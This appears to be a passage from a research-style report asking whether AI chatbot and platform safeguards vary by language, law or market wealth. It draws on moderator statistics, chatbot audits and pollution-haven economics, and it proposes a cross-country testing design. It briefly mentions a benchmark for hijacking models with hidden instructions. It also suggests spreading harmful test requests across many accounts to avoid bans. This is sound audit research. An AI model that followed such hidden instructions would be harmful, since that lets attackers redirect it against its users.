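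In guidance published on 7 July, the Forum also advises developers to report results by language and type of harm instead of combining them into one score. Eight weeks later, Anthropic, a Forum member, published the pooled figures for Fable 5.1. The advice was about weapons and hacking, but the reasoning applies just as well to requests about drugs or self-harm.

### The promises made in New Delhi

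At India's AI summit in February 2026, major AI companies committed to sharing data on how people use their models and to developing benchmarks for performance in many languages. That description comes from Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI programme, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum says the commitments reflect the need for evaluations suited to neglected languages and cultures.

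If exam scores count as performance, a company could publish its model's scores in Marathi and claim to have kept its commitment without checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Marathi.

There is little sign so far that the commitments have widened safety testing. In July, the Forum still described coverage as limited. In September, Anthropic tested harmful requests in the same seven languages it had used for Opus 4.6 early in the year, and Hindi is the only one of India's 22 official languages among them. But it is too early to judge the commitments after less than a year, because good benchmarks take time to build.

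Groups outside the companies may do some of the work. Digital Watch reports that the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, whose founders include research groups in India and Brazil, launched at the same summit. The network planned to start building multilingual benchmarks within a year.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the launch audience an example of what existing tests miss. Speakers of some African languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that translates as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the phrase literally could overlook an emergency. A test that counts refusals would not detect this problem in any language, because the woman has asked for nothing harmful.

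Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for AI safety and ethics at Microsoft, said the difficulty was extending careful work with local communities to thousands of languages. Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant said "there is no penalty of not being safe". That is too strong for the EU, which can impose large fines, but it is much closer to the truth for languages. None of the rules in California, the EU or Australia described so far includes a fine specifically for leaving a language such as Swahili out of safety tests.

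### Which governments test models

A government can test how a model behaves in its country's languages, but testing before release requires the developer's cooperation, which few governments seem to have. Britain is an exception. The Fable 5.2 card has a section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review. The British and American institutes also helped create a benchmark that Anthropic uses to measure whether attackers can hijack a model with hidden instructions.

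Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the New Delhi launch that Kenya was the only country from the Global South among the international AI safety institutes. Kenya took part in the joint test led by Singapore, from which Kenyans could learn how the two models tested behaved in Swahili. Both models were already public, so the test came too late to change them before release.

Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab co-founded the new network, expects that many countries won't have a safety institute soon. She suggests using government purchasing instead. A health ministry buying a chatbot for its clinics could refuse to sign the contract until the supplier had shown test results in the languages its patients speak, for the finished product rather than the model alone. The ministry wouldn't need a new AI law, but it would need someone who could judge the results. Purchasing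 wouldn't give the ministry control over chatbots that people download themselves.

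## Is the cause law, language or money?

A health ministry that finds a chatbot less safe in its clinics than in German ones needs to know why before it can fix the problem. If the company added a safeguard only because the EU required it, a similar law might help. If the cause is language or revenue, the ministry may itself have to pay for the missing data or testing.

These causes are hard to separate because they often occur together. The table compares five countries as markets for a social network such as Facebook. The revenue column is a rough judgement.

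| Country | Languages | Does the EU's Digital Services Act apply? | Likely revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German | Yes | High |
| Estonia | Estonian | Yes | Low, because few people live there |
| Ireland | English | Yes | High per user, modest in total |
| United States | English | No | Highest |
| Nigeria | English, Hausa, Yoruba and others | No | Low |

A German writing in German and a Nigerian writing in Hausa differ in law, language and the money they bring in, so a gap in safeguards between them could come from any of the three. Comparing Germany with Estonia keeps the law the same but changes the language, and comparing Ireland with the United States does the opposite. An American and a Nigerian who both write in English differ mainly in the money they bring in, though Facebook also faces far more scrutiny in Washington than in Abuja.

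### One law, many languages

The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms report on their moderators' language skills at least every six months, according to the European Commission. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), from the Danish government research centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, collects the figures for the second half of 2025. The table divides these figures by rounded estimates of the number of native speakers. Meta gives one figure for Facebook and Instagram together.

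| Language | Native speakers | Facebook and Instagram moderators | Per million speakers | TikTok moderators | Per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 million | 659 | 7.3 | 366 | 4.1 |
| Italian | 60 million | 433 | 7.2 | 234 | 3.9 |
| Polish | 40 million | 126 | 3.2 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Danish | 6 million | 25 | 4.2 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Slovak | 5 million | 61 | 12.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Latvian | 1.5 million | 2 | 1.3 | 5 | 3.3 |

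The same EU law covers all six languages, so it can't explain why Meta has about nine times as many moderators per speaker for Slovak as for Latvian. Meta's two Latvian-speaking moderators are too few to cover nights and holidays. The law requires platforms to disclose their language coverage but doesn't set a minimum number of moderators.

Money doesn't explain the pattern well either. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati concludes that Nordic and eastern European languages are disadvantaged, and they do have fewer moderators in total. But Slovak has more moderators per speaker than German on both platforms, although Slovakia is a smaller and poorer market, and it isn't clear why.

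Danish does better than Polish in the table, as one would expect if companies spent more on richer users, but the advantage disappears when moderators are counted per Facebook user instead of per speaker. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives figures for the first half of 2025 that work out at 5.2 moderators per million users in Denmark and 5.5 in Poland. Germany and Austria together have 17, Slovakia 21 and Latvia 2.7.

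User counts also have problems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

Languages spoken on several continents distort the comparison most. Meta's 1,923 Portuguese-speaking moderators come to 192 per million people in Portugal, but only 8 per million of the world's 240 million or so native speakers. Meta says its Portuguese and Spanish teams provide global coverage, so many of them probably review posts from Brazil. Spanish and Portuguese speakers make up more than 60% of the moderators Meta reported to the EU. A reader who took the totals at face value would greatly overestimate how many moderators protect Europeans.

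Dividing moderators by the amount of content avoids part of this problem. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* did this for X and YouTube. On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had only 7–9% as many moderators per unit of content as English. YouTube had more moderators per unit of content for most EU languages than for English, but fewer for Spanish and Portuguese. The law could explain this, since most Spanish and Portuguese posts come from outside the EU. Money could equally explain it, since Latin Americans probably bring in less advertising revenue than Europeans.

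*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, with the staff Twitter reported for August to October 2023, human reviewers could have looked at about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% in Spanish. National law may be part of the reason, since German and Spanish moderation developed under different rules. A 2017 German law required large networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours.

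Moderator counts are also an incomplete measure of protection. Few platforms say whether their moderators work full-time, and software does most of the moderation. In the first half of 2025, software made about 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions, found that platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU and its close neighbours.

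Automation doesn't remove the differences between languages, but its errors are hard to compare. Meta later reversed 18.5% of its automated decisions on German posts and 10.2% of those on Latvian posts. The Latvian rate may be lower because the software is more accurate in Latvian, because Latvians appeal less often, or because Meta has so few Latvian moderators that it misses more of the software's mistakes.

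Both companies have since reported fewer moderators in total. Meta's EU figure fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in its latest report, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Disclosure has not closed the gaps in language coverage either. Kroet (2024) noted that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish, and it still had none at the end of 2025.

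### One language, several countries

Comparing English speakers in different countries can reveal differences that language can't explain. Some come from the model's assumptions about where its users live.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) studied how chatbots answer questions about public rules when the user doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Chinese. They tested four American and three Chinese models on every prompt, under three kinds of standing instructions. A bilingual reader labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose rules it assumed.

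With no added instructions, the American models assumed American rules in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts and the rules of another single country in 1.2%. The rest of the answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told all seven models to give only one answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. Every model, including the Chinese ones, assumed American rules more often when prompted in English than in Chinese.

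An English speaker in Lagos or Dublin who forgets to name a country is therefore much more likely to get American rules than Nigerian or Irish ones. Neither local law nor poverty explains this, because Wang and Suresh also cite a report of chatbots giving Canadians American tax advice. They suggest that English training text about institutions may be disproportionately American.

The audit varied the prompt's language, not the user's location. It ran some models locally and the others through their APIs, whereas a consumer app can often tell which country a user is in. Real users also give more context than a five-word prompt. The result shows a model's default behavior, which matters most to deployers who don't add the user's location themselves.

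The same default is dangerous when somebody needs a crisis line. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, researchers in Wrocław, tested 29 chatbots for *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025) by posing as users whose suicidal thoughts were becoming more serious. None met the full standard for an adequate response, and about half met a looser one. Kotas said most gave American emergency numbers by default, and only slightly more than half gave the right number once they knew the user's location.

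The Verge ran a smaller test from London for *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (2025). ChatGPT and Gemini promptly offered British helplines. Most of the others gave foreign numbers, told the reporter to look for a helpline himself or didn't engage. Britain is rich, English-speaking and fairly strict about online safety, so none of the three causes explains why a Londoner would get an American number. ChatGPT and Gemini show that companies can fix the problem, but a test from one rich city doesn't show whether they have fixed it for users in Accra.

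Law can still lead to different safeguards in countries that share a language. Character.AI added age assurance for Australians after their regulator asked questions. But safeguards can also differ for other reasons. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and kept it in other English-speaking countries, probably for political reasons. Peugeot gave Chilean buyers four more airbags than Argentine buyers, and Global NCAP named no Chilean rule that required them.

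### Do companies move to places with weaker rules?

Economists have studied a similar question about pollution since the 1970s. According to the "pollution haven" hypothesis, strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. Early studies mostly found little sign of this. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995), by Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, found relatively little evidence of large effects.

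Countries with strict rules also tend to have good ports, skilled workers and reliable courts, which attract factories, so a simple comparison between countries can hide the effect of the rules. Later researchers followed the same industries or companies over time and found clearer effects.

| Study | What it compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Levinson and Taylor, *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) | US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries, 1977–1986 | For the average industry, regulatory costs explain extra net imports equal to 10% of the growth in trade |
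| Hanna, *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) | American multinationals more and less affected by the Clean Air Act | Affected companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9% |
| Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) | Battery recycling before and after the US tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009 | Recycling in Mexico grew, and babies born within two miles of the plants had worse health |

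The average effects are modest, and Hanna found that heavily regulated companies didn't favour developing countries when they expanded abroad. But the third study shows that the harm can be severe when compliance is expensive and the work is easy to move, as it is with used batteries, which can cross the border by lorry.

This research is more relevant to where AI companies test their products than to what they sell. A factory that moves to Mexico can still sell to Americans, just as Uber could test cars in Arizona and later use the software elsewhere. But a chatbot company can give Kenyans a weaker filter without moving anything. The modest effects found for pollution may therefore underestimate how readily companies vary cheap safeguards, and may overestimate how readily they vary expensive ones built into the model.

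The methods of these studies apply to chatbots better than their estimates do. Economists found the effect by following the same companies as the rules changed, and researchers could study chatbots the same way.

### A study that could separate the causes

Such a study would send the same requests to the same chatbot from matched accounts in several countries. Suppose it tested a safeguard that Australia requires but New Zealand and Nigeria don't.

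| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| English in Australia and New Zealand | Language and wealth | Law |
| English in New Zealand and Nigeria | Language and the lack of a legal requirement | Money or scrutiny |
| English and Hausa, both in Nigeria | Law and money | Language |

Testers would send each request in a new conversation, on the same day and in random order. Graders would not know which country an answer came from.

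New Zealand is also a much smaller market than Australia, so the first comparison isn't perfect. Testing in both countries before and after an Australian law takes effect would help. If the refusal rate rose from 90% to 96% in Australia and from 90% to 92% in New Zealand, the law's estimated effect would be 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting New Zealand's increase removes improvements that the company made for everyone. But if the company responded to the Australian law by changing the product worldwide, the rate would rise equally in both countries and this method would miss the effect. The testers would then need to look at the timing and ask the company why it made the change.

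The number of requests depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the true refusal rates are 95% in one country and 90% in another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of requests needed in each country is then

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10] ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430**

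The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the squared gap, so small gaps are much harder to detect. Telling a 99% refusal rate from a 98% one takes about 2,300 requests per country. Leading chatbots already refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so testers would do better to use harder ones, where models fail more often.

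The 430 requests must also differ from one another. Sending 43 requests ten times each would provide less information, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again.

Sending the same requests in both countries can reduce the number needed. Suppose that out of every 100 requests, four get a harmful answer in both countries, six only in New Zealand and one only in Australia. The refusal rates are still 90% and 95%, but only the seven requests with different results matter for the comparison. About 220 requests would then be enough.

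Sending 430 English requests from each of the three countries and 430 in Hausa from Nigeria would take 1,720 conversations, or about 57 hours of typing at two minutes each. A small team could manage that, but the other obstacles are harder to overcome.

- **Location:** A company may check the phone number, payment card and app store as well as the internet connection. A VPN could give the wrong result, so the study needs people in each country.
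- **Bans:** An account that sends hundreds of harmful requests may break the company's terms and lose access. Spreading the requests over many accounts reduces this risk.
- **Experiments by the company:** Developers often try new features on randomly chosen users. Two accounts in Auckland may therefore get different safeguards, which is another reason to use many accounts.
- **Updates:** The company may change the model or its filters halfway through, so all the countries have to finish each batch together.
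- **Illegal material:** Testers can't lawfully try to generate child sexual abuse images in most places, even to check that a filter works.
- **Grading:** The Hausa answers need Hausa speakers, and different graders may apply different standards.

Researchers and journalists have used parts of this design. The tracker study compared visits to the same websites from ten countries, and Reuters and WIRED tested Grok in both the US and the UK. None of these projects sent a large set of identical chatbot requests from matched accounts in several countries on the same days.

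Regulators may be better placed to run these tests, because they can ask a company for test accounts that the company won't ban. Regulators from Australia, Ireland, South Africa and Fiji already belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. All four countries use English, but they differ widely in laws and wealth.
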